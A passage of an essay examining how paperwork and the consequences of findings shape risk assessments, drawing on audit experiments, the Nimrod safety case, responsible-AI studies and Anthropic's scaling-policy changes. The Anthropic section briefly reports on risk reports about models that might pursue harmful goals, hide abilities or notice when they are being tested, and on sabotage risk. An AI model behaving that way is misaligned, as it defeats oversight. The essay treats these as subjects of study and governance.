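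The researchers also suspected that staff would expect to regret a mistake less if they made it by leaving the form unchanged. Of the possible explanations, this is the closest to self-protection, but the answers to their follow-up questions did not support it. Those questions may have been poor, since they mixed fear of making the wrong change with concern about working hours. Still, the experiment suggests that paperwork can distort a judgment even when nobody intends to deceive or avoid blame.

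A reviewer who opens the previous version's file and edits it could easily do the same. If that file rated age discrimination as a low risk, she has to notice the new test result, decide it matters and overwrite a rating her company has already accepted.

### When dividing a judgment into parts helps

Forms also differ in how they divide up a judgment. In *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors’ Ability*, Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis gave auditors a case based on a real company that had experienced fraud. The auditors assessed its control environment, the general conditions that make fraud easier or harder to commit. One group recorded evidence that supported their conclusion, a second listed the most important strengths and weaknesses of the control environment as a whole, and a third listed strengths and weaknesses for each of its components.

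The auditors then rated how likely each of ten fraud risk factors was to be a problem. Those who had worked through the components gave ratings that were more favourable than the others' and lower in quality, even though their form looked the most thorough. Even a troubled company usually has more strengths than weaknesses, so auditors who have to document more evidence tend to record more that is favourable. Each weakness then counts for less, much as in the dilution effect that Tetlock and Boettger found in students.

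A second auditor then reviewed each file. Reviewers with more experience of fraud assessments made up for more of the problem, so a bad form does less damage when a knowledgeable colleague reads the file. A company whose reviewers are all new to AI risk would have less of this protection.

Another experiment had the opposite result. In *Can combining judgment decomposition and notetaking improve group auditors' sensitivity*, Backof, Christensen and colleagues (2025) studied 88 audit partners and managers planning the audit of a group of companies. The difficult part of such an audit is often a qualitative risk, one that a subsidiary's figures do not reveal, such as a local manager with a history of ignoring the rules.

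Some participants judged each subsidiary as a whole. Others used a method of taking notes and breaking the judgment into parts. They were better than the first group at identifying and responding to qualitative risks, and no worse at responding to quantitative ones. Earlier attempts to improve auditors' response to qualitative risk had failed, so this is good evidence that writing can improve a risk judgment. But the method combined both steps, so the result doesn't show how much either contributed alone.

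The participants in this second experiment were more senior than typical audit staff, which may partly explain the different results. The purpose of the writing probably matters too. Notes can remind a reviewer of a risk that is easy to overlook, but a long list of strengths and weaknesses can make that risk harder to notice. For the hiring tool, a form with a question about which groups the test data cover poorly would direct the reviewer's attention to older applicants.

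### Whether a fuller record reduces the blame

The idea that assessors write files to protect themselves depends on the files protecting them. *The Impact of Requiring Audit Documentation on Judgments of Audit Quality* (McNellis, Sweeney and Dalton, 2021) tested this by asking law students, as stand-ins for legal professionals, to judge an auditor after a failed audit. The key questions in the case were whether the auditor had investigated evidence that did not fit her conclusion and whether she had documented the investigation.

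When the rules did not require documentation, the students thought better of the audit and held the auditor less responsible if she had done the work. Documenting it as well brought no significant further benefit. When the rules did require documentation, the work helped her only if she had documented it.

The auditor had done the same investigation in both cases, but the duty to document took away the protection that unrecorded work would have given her. A reviewer who has run ten tests and written up only six therefore has a reason to write up the other four instead of running an eleventh, even if the eleventh would reveal more about the product.

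The experiment gives less support to the idea that documentation can replace the work. The record that protected the auditor described a real investigation into awkward evidence. In the earlier arithmetic, the assessor's file protected her even if she had done no testing, but the experiment doesn't show that lawyers would be that lenient. Law students reading a short case may also be more trusting than a lawyer whose client has lost money.

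A file can also make things worse for its author. The Journal of Accountancy describes a claim against an audit firm that failed to detect a theft. The firm's working papers showed that its auditor knew the thief had access to the bank accounts, blank cheques and signature stamps, and had the bank statements delivered to his desk. The planning documents identified the lack of separation between these duties as a weakness, but did not link it to a higher risk or to the tests the auditors then performed. No one had acted on the recorded warning, and the record became evidence against the firm.

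### Michael Power on managing the risk to oneself

The sociologist Michael Power offers a broader explanation of why such files grow. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), he distinguishes primary risks, the dangers an expert is supposed to deal with, from secondary risks, the dangers to the reputation of the expert or the organisation. For the hiring reviewer, unfair rejection of older applicants is a primary risk, and a scandal in which her name appears on the approval is a secondary one.

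Power argues that as the public and regulators demand more accountability, organisations focus more on secondary risks. To show that they had a proper process, they build internal control systems that outsiders can inspect. Professionals become more reluctant to give frank opinions, and add qualifications and small print to the ones they do give. An organisation can then be very active in managing risk without making people outside it any safer.

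A reviewer may sincerely regard completing the file as her job, because her company has designed the job that way. In Power's account, no one has to be frightened into making a choice she believes is worse.

Evidence against the theory is harder to identify, because managing one's reputation and preventing harm often require the same action. For example, the surest way to avoid a scandal about age discrimination is to sell a tool that does not discriminate. The two goals require different actions when harm is hard to see or takes years to appear, or when outsiders can judge the process but not the product. Power's essay is an argument about a general trend and does not measure how often this happens. The "procedural defence" that probation officials described to Hood and Rothstein fits the theory well, but the best-known failure of safety paperwork fits it only partly.

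### How the Nimrod safety case missed a fire risk

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and collected in a bay next to a fuel tank, where it touched a very hot air duct. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no automatic system for putting out fires.

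The danger had existed for decades. The manufacturers introduced one design flaw when they installed the duct in about 1969, another when they extended the hot-air system in about 1979, and a third when they added permanent mid-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

The Nimrod also had a safety case, which is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulations made such documents compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated how the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had missed the fire risk, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009. Its executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says the crash would not have happened if those involved had prepared the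 safety case with proper care.

The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the review in the London Review of Books. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases. A team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems produced a list of hazards but left 40 per cent of them "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". For many, the reports only recommended further work. Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct, was among those that nobody had properly assessed. At the 2004 handover meetings, BAE Systems gave the other attendees the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not tell them how many hazards remained unresolved.

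The others could have found out by reading the reports. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read them carefully. The team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". A hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, and everyone involved should have taken that as a warning.

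In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had played no part in writing the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed. The final approval took place during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon.

### Whether fear of blame explains what went wrong

Fear of blame is only a small part of the Nimrod review's explanation, although the case is often told as a warning about defensive paperwork. Most of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a formality. The ministry was also trying to cut the costs of its support services by 20 per cent in five years, which distracted managers from safety.

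Haddon-Cave says that military safety cases were often long because consultants wanted to justify their invoices and give their reports a "thud factor". Many gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. They also tended to be written to show that an aircraft was safe, when they should have been written to find out how it might be unsafe. Someone who starts from a conclusion can easily collect evidence for it, whether they are afraid of an inspector or just in a hurry.

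After 14 people died and an investigator examined the safety case, its signatures and length gave little protection to the people who had written it. The review singled out ten people for significant criticism, eight of whom had worked on the document. Gaps in their own files were part of the evidence of what they had failed to do.

It is also uncertain how much harm the document did. The paperwork did not create the dangerous combination of fuel and heat, which existed long before anyone wrote a safety case. Haddon-Cave believes safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. That would be true if somebody would otherwise have looked for the fire risk, but people were already so confident in the aircraft that perhaps nobody would have.

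H73 looks more obvious in hindsight than it was among all the other entries. But anyone reading the safety case could have seen that it was unfinished, because 40 per cent of its hazards were unresolved, even without knowing which one would cause a crash. That information was on paper two years before the accident. The record failed because the people responsible for checking it did not read it, and a shorter record, or none, would have given them even less to find.

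### When a written plan reduces risk

In *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (2022), the safety researchers Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae examine how documents such as safety plans and risk assessments can make work less safe outside military aviation. An organisation may treat a plan as proof that it has controlled a hazard when it has only described it. Managers then become more confident, although the equipment and the work haven't changed.

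On this view, a plan reduces risk when it leads somebody to change the work, for instance by moving a fuel line, and when the people doing the work know about the plan and can use it. The Nimrod safety case met neither condition. In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson and his colleagues found that the corrections companies made after safety audits mostly dealt with paperwork and seldom with serious hazards. A missing signature is easy for an auditor to spot and cheap for a company to fix.

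British railways had a similar problem. After a crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999, a former railway inspector told the public inquiry that audits "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened on the ground. Haddon-Cave quotes this evidence to show that his criticisms were not new. Auditors rarely asked whether the safety case itself was good enough.

Evidence from offshore oil is more encouraging. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, points out that the recurring major accidents on North Sea oil installations stopped after safety cases were introduced. Operators write safety cases while designing an installation and use the hazard analysis to change the design, which gives the document a chance to prevent harm. But major accidents are rare, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of better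 equipment or the shock of earlier disasters.

Sujan et al. (2016) note that studies have found a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulators. This doesn't show that they fail, and practitioners who know the Nimrod case well have kept using them. *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual from the UK's Military Aviation Authority, calls them good practice because they make the operator, who understands the system, responsible for finding its risks. Haddon-Cave himself says they are "invaluable" when people use them properly.

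### What carries over to AI safety cases

AI developers have begun to write safety cases and risk reports, and some of the Nimrod's problems could easily recur. A company that has sold three versions of a hiring tool without a complaint may assume that the fourth is safe anyway. Its history would be even weaker evidence than the Nimrod's, because an aircraft fire is obvious and unfair rankings may go unnoticed for years.

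An AI safety case also has to rely more on argument. Engineers who suspected H73 could have inspected the bay, measured the duct's temperature and seen how close the fuel came to it. Nobody can inspect a language model in the same way to find out whether it will behave badly in an untested situation. The author has to explain why success in the tests should carry over to real use, and Piercey's results suggest that phrases such as "unlikely" or "adequately mitigated" could hide a great deal of doubt in that explanation.

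AI products also change faster than aircraft. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had to reconstruct the reasoning behind a design that was over thirty years old, while an AI company may have to revise its safety case every few months. Frequent revision should keep the document current, but it also means starting each time from the previous version's answers, which led the audit staff to miss changes in risk.

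The audit experiments are better evidence about AI risk assessors than the Nimrod case, because they compared people who did the same task with different paperwork. But they studied accounting risks, where auditors have long experience and established tests, and most of the effects involved ratings in a hypothetical case. In a comparable experiment for AI, reviewers would all get the same test results for a hiring tool. Some would edit an old safety case and others would write a new one, and researchers would count how many in each group noticed the age gap.

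## What happens to risk assessments inside companies that build AI?

Evidence about doctors and auditors applies to AI risk assessors only by analogy. Studies of people who work on AI avoid that problem, but most are interview studies and few are experiments.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, from 2019 to August 2025, of "responsible AI" in industry, a broad label for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Interviews were used in 106 of the studies, surveys in 28 and workshops in 26. Only two included a controlled experiment. The research therefore shows much more about what AI staff say they do than about what causes them to do it.

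According to a review by Deng and colleagues, responsible-AI work has become more professional and routine, and companies increasingly use toolkits, guidelines and documentation. But staff often lack the training or support to do the work well, and the tools seldom fit particular products. The reviewers want companies to build this work into everyday development instead of treating it as "compliance artifacts". They also want regulators to care more about the substance of the work than about whether companies followed procedure.

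### Risk templates that few people filled in

People who volunteer for interviews about responsible AI tend to care about it already. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for people who did not. They spent about 22 hours in 2023 watching meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation, and interviewed two members of its governance team and three data scientists.

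The governance team had prepared templates, workflows and training, but most staff ignored the risk assessment templates. In the project meetings that governance staff attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. A data scientist completing a design template filled in only the part about data sources, which she needed for her own task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. One developer said she would use the risk templates only if the organisation made her. Another team completed them only afterwards, to show clients that it had complied.

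A client reading that team's file might not be able to tell that nobody had used it to make a decision. Such a file is also likely to be one-sided, since people in Tetlock and colleagues' 1989 experiment wrote more one-sided thoughts after committing to a position. But indifference seems to explain the team's behaviour better than fear of blame does, because staff at this organisation thought the subject had little to do with their work. Nahar and colleagues cite several other studies in which documentation became just a compliance task, but their own observations come from a single organisation that did not let them record anything.

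They also ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI. Some read ordinary stories about harm from AI, while others read surprising and severe ones related to their own products. In one of the surprising stories, software that schedules lift repairs neglects the only lift a disabled employee can use, because few people ride in it. Practitioners who read the surprising stories spent ten times as long identifying possible harms and found five times as many new categories of harm. The researchers varied the stories but not what people had to record or who would check it. Still, the result suggests that a blank field on a form does little to help people identify harms if they believe their product is harmless.

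### Trusting other companies' paperwork

For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK about how companies assess AI. Thirteen described a rush to adopt AI without properly considering the risks. Eleven thought companies relied too much on good faith and assumptions, and ten said they had to trust blindly that other companies followed the rules. Six mentioned a lack of systematic testing for bias, the kind of test the hiring reviewer needs.

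Two participants, both in IT infrastructure or security, mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off. Such pressure would make auditors more lenient, so a company that expected it would have less reason to fear the audit or to test thoroughly. Two people are too few to show how common such pressure is. The researchers also recruited participants through their own networks and interviewed no machine learning engineers, so the answers mostly describe how other staff see compliance.

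In these studies, risk assessments could rarely stop anything. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an assessment could in principle halt development of the next product.

### How a finding could stop Anthropic

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it repeatedly. In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic (2026) explains that the original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated level of dangerous capability, the company had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and included filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic left ASL-4 and the levels above it largely undefined.

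In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If it couldn't build the safeguards in time, it would have to pause. But Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the commitment always had an escape clause. In the policy's first version, the clause covered only an extreme emergency. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones.

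The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes another important revision, from October 2024. From then on, assessors had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of using tests that the company had specified in advance. This favoured caution because it put the burden of proof on whoever thought the model was safe. But it also gave assessors a conclusion to argue for, much as the military safety cases that Haddon-Cave criticised did.

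By the earlier arithmetic on thresholds, a company that considered only its own costs would want stronger evidence before reporting a finding that would be expensive to act on. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and overlooking it would cost the company 100, so the expected cost of not reporting it is 30. On the same evidence, the company would report the capability if doing so cost 5 because it had to add some filters, but not if doing so cost 60 because development had to stop for a year.

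Anthropic's evidence was often uncertain. The company reports that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished.

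### Pressure to find that a model was not dangerous

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the writing of version 3. In February 2026 he published an account of how the old policy had affected the company's work, including the "distortive pressures" it had put on risk assessment.

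Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, which would have required the company to protect the models from government-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or giving security so much priority that the effect would be similar. He also thought that a pause by one company would do little for the public, because competitors would carry on. Staff therefore knew that reporting a crossed threshold could badly damage the company for no obvious gain. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards would be ready.

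He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, and he was in a good position to see the company's decisions. But people can sincerely adopt a convenient conclusion, as many participants in the 1989 experiment seem to have done. An assessor who had done this would also report that her judgment was reasonable.

Karnofsky's admission that commercial pressure reached the risk assessors is more believable because it does not flatter his employer. But he also had a reason to make it, because he had been campaigning inside the company for a new policy since February 2025, and one of his main arguments for it is that the old one distorted judgments. Williams and Freund accept the argument, noting that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. However, they reason from how the policy worked and do not report having seen the assessments.

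One of Anthropic's decisions fits the idea that a company's risk findings are affected by how burdensome they would be to act on. In May 2025, the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The safeguards were manageable for Anthropic, and it accepted that they might be a response to a false alarm.

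The other decision concerned models that can do AI research. A model would cross the lower of two thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public log of policy changes on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "more subjective" judgments than the company would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a case identifying the main dangers from models that pursue harmful goals and explaining how it had reduced them. The company published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

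This comparison is weak evidence of distortion. The evidence that the model had crossed the threshold may have been weaker in the second case, and the company voluntarily did some of the work that crossing it would have required.

The pressure Karnofsky describes also differs from fear of an auditor. A doctor who orders an unnecessary scan protects herself by being cautious. At Anthropic, a cautious finding would have been easy to defend to any outside reader, but a lenient one protected the company's business. Although the old policy required assessors to write down their reasons, Karnofsky attributes the pressure to the consequences of a finding, not to the writing.

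### When the rules directed the effort

Karnofsky thinks the old policy also affected how staff spent their time. To meet ASL-3, the company concentrated on a few security measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to steal a model. He considers those limits a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected less exciting improvements that would have protected it against many kinds of attack. He adds that people who have to carry out a safety rule they find unreasonable may try to satisfy its wording instead of its purpose.

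The first version of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment every three months. According to the change log, this forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones and better methods, so the company extended the interval to six months. In 2024 it also admitted to finishing one round of tests three days late. Anthropic said the delay gave staff time to improve how they drew out the model's abilities, which made the tests better. An auditor who checked only the schedule would have recorded a failure.

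The longer interval suggests that Anthropic took the problem seriously, although a three-day delay is trivial and the company had a reason to present its lapse favourably. The time went on repeated testing rather than paperwork, so a duty to test can displace better testing, just as a duty to document decisions can.

### A report that exposed weaknesses

Karnofsky also describes a case where documentation helped. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, he worked on the company's report explaining to its board and the public why its safeguards met the standard. By gathering information from across the company, staff learned where the protection was weakest and which parts of their argument mattered most.

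The report continued to influence decisions after Anthropic published it. Staff sometimes proposed exempting a customer from the filters or changing the filters. Colleagues often replied that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Karnofsky thinks this discouraged changes that would have increased risk, but didn't make any particular change impossible.

These colleagues knew before deciding that they would have to justify their decision, one of the conditions under which Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability tends to improve judgment. But having to explain any change could also lead a company to keep a filter that blocks legitimate biology research. Karnofsky does not report how many proposals staff dropped or how many of those would have been dangerous, and people who help write a report may overestimate its value.

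Karnofsky also credits the policy with getting many departments to cooperate on the filters, which required changes to production systems, customer support and partner agreements. He thinks that without a public goal, only some teams would have prioritized the work and the protection would have been weak. Anthropic also counts the filters among the policy's successes, but Karnofsky remains unsure whether they deserved so much effort.

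Whether the policy's effects were helpful or harmful seems to depend on whether the company could meet its requirements. ASL-3 was demanding but achievable, so staff had a reason to find the gaps and close them. For the later thresholds, Karnofsky saw no achievable safeguards, so finding a gap would have led to a pause instead of a repair.

### More reporting, with less depending on the result

Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic has revised it several times since, most recently on 8 July with version 3.4.

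| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If a model crosses a threshold | Anthropic must have the required safeguards or pause | Anthropic follows its own published plans and recommends stronger safeguards to the whole industry |
| When Anthropic must delay | When it lacks the safeguards, unless the escape clause applies | If it has a clear lead at the AI research threshold, or if every competitor there has strong safeguards and it does not |
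| What assessors write | A case that the model is far from the threshold or the safeguards are adequate | An assessment of the overall risk, with reasons for going ahead |
| Outside scrutiny | Experts comment on assessments | A published review in some cases, and a yearly check of procedures |

Anthropic still has to keep its ASL-3 protections. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its public models and the riskiest models it uses internally. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets nonbinding goals for security and other safety work, but the company has committed to report publicly on whether it meets them.

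Karnofsky argues that assessors can be more honest in a Risk Report because they only have to describe the risk and no longer have to show that the company has met a standard. So Anthropic responded to distorted assessments by writing more assessments and making less depend on their conclusions. If this works, it suggests that the consequences attached to the assessments distorted them more than documenting them did.

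If Anthropic finds that AI poses a high risk across the industry, and partly justifies going ahead by comparing itself with competitors, it must still add four analyses to its report. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, its board and the trust that helps to govern the company must also approve the report. These requirements are far less burdensome than a pause, but an assessor can avoid them by judging the risk to be lower.

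The headings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) give some idea of how the new format works. The company devotes more than sixty pages to the danger that its models might act on harmful goals. It lists as limitations that the models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may notice more often that they are being tested, than it believes. A defensive writer might leave out such doubts. But the headings of the main claims use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", and Piercey found that people consider such wording easier to justify than numbers.

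### What critics fear from weaker commitments

Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, worry that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. Breaking that commitment would have attracted public criticism and perhaps action from regulators. They expect a weaker reaction to a Risk Report that admits a high risk but justifies the release. Other companies may also use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adopting Risk Reports.

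On balance, though, they came to view the change more favourably. They consider three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, and fallen behind as a result. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option because it is honest, and they had already thought a pause unlikely.

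The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is harsher. It argues that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. This objection applies whether or not the old policy distorted assessments, because some people had made choices on the understanding that Anthropic would pause.

Williams and Freund also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal to become at least as good at finding ways around the company's own filters as all the outsiders it pays to do so through its bug bounty programme. In October 2026 Anthropic marked the goal as complete, nearly three months early, after comparing its automated system with several months of bounty results. It chose the goal, ran the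 comparison and judged the result itself. It did publish the original wording, so outsiders can at least see whether the goal later became easier.

The yearly outside review will not fill this gap, because Anthropic limits it to whether the company followed its main procedures. A reviewer could give high marks for method to people whose judgments were slightly worse, as in the forecasting tournament.

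Anthropic can also relieve pressure on an assessment by changing the threshold. It said that crossing the lower AI research threshold was increasingly hard to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3 abolished that threshold and left a single one, roughly equal to the higher of the old two. The timing looks convenient, although Karnofsky had begun pushing for a rewrite a year earlier. In July the company narrowed the definition again, so that a model would not cross the threshold if AI greatly sped up research but overall progress was not accelerating. Anthropic says the threshold was always meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement. It recorded both changes publicly, so critics can judge them.

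### What Anthropic found after dropping the pause

The AI research threshold soon provided an informal test of the new policy. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also reaches it if AI helps double the pace of progress.

Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR reviewed the unredacted version of this part of the report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. It thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

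An example in the policy shows how fine this distinction is. If computing power and efficiency together normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means an 81-fold improvement, while increasing it by a factor of 1.97 means about a 76-fold improvement. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to be confident about such a difference, so the verdict depends heavily on how assessors treat uncertainty.

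METR's criticism is the best available evidence that a public assessment at Anthropic was more reassuring than the private evidence behind it. It does not show that anyone skewed the judgment to protect the company. Anthropic says it removed confidential material that could help other developers advance faster, and such omissions alone can make a public report misleading. METR criticised the report even though it is not a complete outsider, having helped to develop the original idea for these policies.

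As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, its filings for investors became franker within weeks. On 26 October it warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. On 9 November it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but said this was uncertain. The next day it announced that Anthropic had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

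On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had declared the threshold met, nine months after dropping its promise to pause.

That sequence fits Karnofsky's claim that a company can report danger more readily when the report does not automatically stop its work. It also offers some reassurance to those who feared that Anthropic would never hold back without the old promise. But the new pause is narrower than the old promise, which covered training as well as release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, although he wants to slow it down.

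Other explanations are just as plausible. AI research may really have sped up between July and November, in which case the old policy might have produced the same finding. The setting may also have mattered, because investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk from them. If lawyers pressed for the franker wording, fear of liability made Anthropic's record more candid, whereas critics of audit-ready records would expect it to make the record less candid.

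The finding is also hard for outsiders to check because it rests on forecasts. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR listed forecasts among the material it could not discuss publicly. Under the policy, Anthropic must arrange a published outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold. A finding about future models may not trigger this requirement, since Anthropic has not said that any released model has crossed the threshold.

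### The missing comparisons

Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the earliest. Nobody at those companies appears to have published an account like Karnofsky's of how a framework affected the people who assess risk, and the experience there could be quite different. Karnofsky suspects that a company with little interest in safety would feel hardly any pressure from a promise to pause, because it would abandon the promise as soon as it became a burden.

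No published experiment appears to have tested how documentation requirements affect AI risk assessors' judgments. Anthropic's policy change cannot isolate that effect, because the company changed its thresholds, reports and consequences at the same time, while its models were becoming more capable. A better test would give similar assessors the same evidence about a model. To measure the effect of consequences, researchers could require the same report from everyone but tell only some assessors that a finding of danger would halt the model's release. To measure the effect of documentation, they could vary the reporting requirements and keep the consequences the same.

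Outsiders may soon be able to observe some of this directly. Amodei wants AI companies to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. If these evaluators can read early drafts, they could see whether assessors' conclusions become more reassuring before publication. METR could not learn this from a finished report.

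## Do people avoid writing risks down?

Fear of lawsuits may have made Anthropic's filings for investors more candid, but it can also discourage companies from recording risks candidly. If a company records a danger and goes ahead anyway, anyone it later harms could use that record as evidence against it.

If the hiring reviewer leaves the age gap out of her file, an auditor reading it cannot tell that anything is missing. Most of the evidence on such omissions therefore comes from court cases in which companies had to hand over internal documents. Those cases are not typical, since they involve only companies that were sued.

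### How a warning becomes evidence

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand relevant documents from the other, usually including emails. A rejected applicant who sued over the hiring tool could ask for the reviewer's messages about age, even if the reviewer never expected an outsider to read them.

The main exception is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary business email does not make it privileged.

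A written warning matters because it shows what the company knew. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if nobody there knew about the defect. But a jury may add punitive damages if it concludes that managers knew of a danger and disregarded it. The forum post *The 6D effect* points out that this knowledge is hard to prove without documents, so a single employee email can make a great difference.

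Whether a reviewer benefits from putting a warning in writing depends on who makes the final decision. If she emails the warning to her manager and he approves the launch, the email protects her but exposes the company. If she approves the launch herself, her written warning counts against both her and the company. The company therefore has a more consistent reason than its staff to avoid written warnings.

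### What lawyers and employers advise

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a 2016 guide from the legal website FindLaw on writing company documents that minimise the risk of litigation. In the guide's example, an engineer notices a possible liability in a design and emails his supervisor. The guide presents the email as a mistake because it may later "implicate the company".

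General Motors (GM) gave its staff more detailed instructions in a confidential memo, which Viscusi (2015) describes in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*. Staff were told to avoid speculation, opinions and emotional language in reports. The words to avoid included "deathtrap" and "Titanic", but also "defect", "safety", "serious" and "problem". "Deathtrap" is a reasonable word to avoid, because a colleague can't learn from it what fails or how often. But an engineer who can't write "defect" or "safety" will struggle to explain why a fault is urgent.

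In *Practical Tips to Minimize Discovery Risks When Using AI Tools*, Gump, Seidman and colleagues (2026) warn clients of the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher that AI transcripts and summaries of meetings give legal opponents more material to demand. Opponents will also look for differences between an AI summary and the formal minutes, so the firm suggests that clients consider whether to use such tools at all.

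Gump and colleagues also tell clients to check that their rules for preserving evidence cover AI prompts, and to record which lawyer supervised an AI task and why, so they are not advising clients to destroy evidence. Still, a company that follows their advice might hold its frankest discussions without a transcript.

The firm was responding to two rulings from early 2026. In *U.S. v. Heppner*, a defendant had used Anthropic's Claude to research legal questions and organise his defence. The court decided that privilege did not cover these conversations, partly because he had used a public version and Claude is not a lawyer. In *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, a Delaware court found that a company had bought a business and then wrongly dismissed its key employees to avoid a further payment to the sellers. Romanek describes the chief executive's chatbot prompts as key evidence of his intentions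 in *Yes, Your CEO's AI Prompts May Be Discoverable (and Can Be Problematic)*. The executive admitted at trial that he had deleted chat logs.

Neither case was about safety. But a reviewer who asks a chatbot whether she can ignore the age gap leaves a record of doubts she might once have kept to herself. She may decide not to ask, like the physicians who feared that an AI tool would log their rejected recommendations.

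### Google's "Communicate with Care"

A large company can use employee training to try to control what outsiders will later read. In 2022, during its lawsuit over Google's dominance of internet search, the US government asked the court to punish the company for misusing attorney-client privilege. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Sanction Google and Compel Disclosure* (2022) alleges that from 2015 at the latest, Google taught new employees to add a lawyer to sensitive emails, mark them as privileged and ask for advice.

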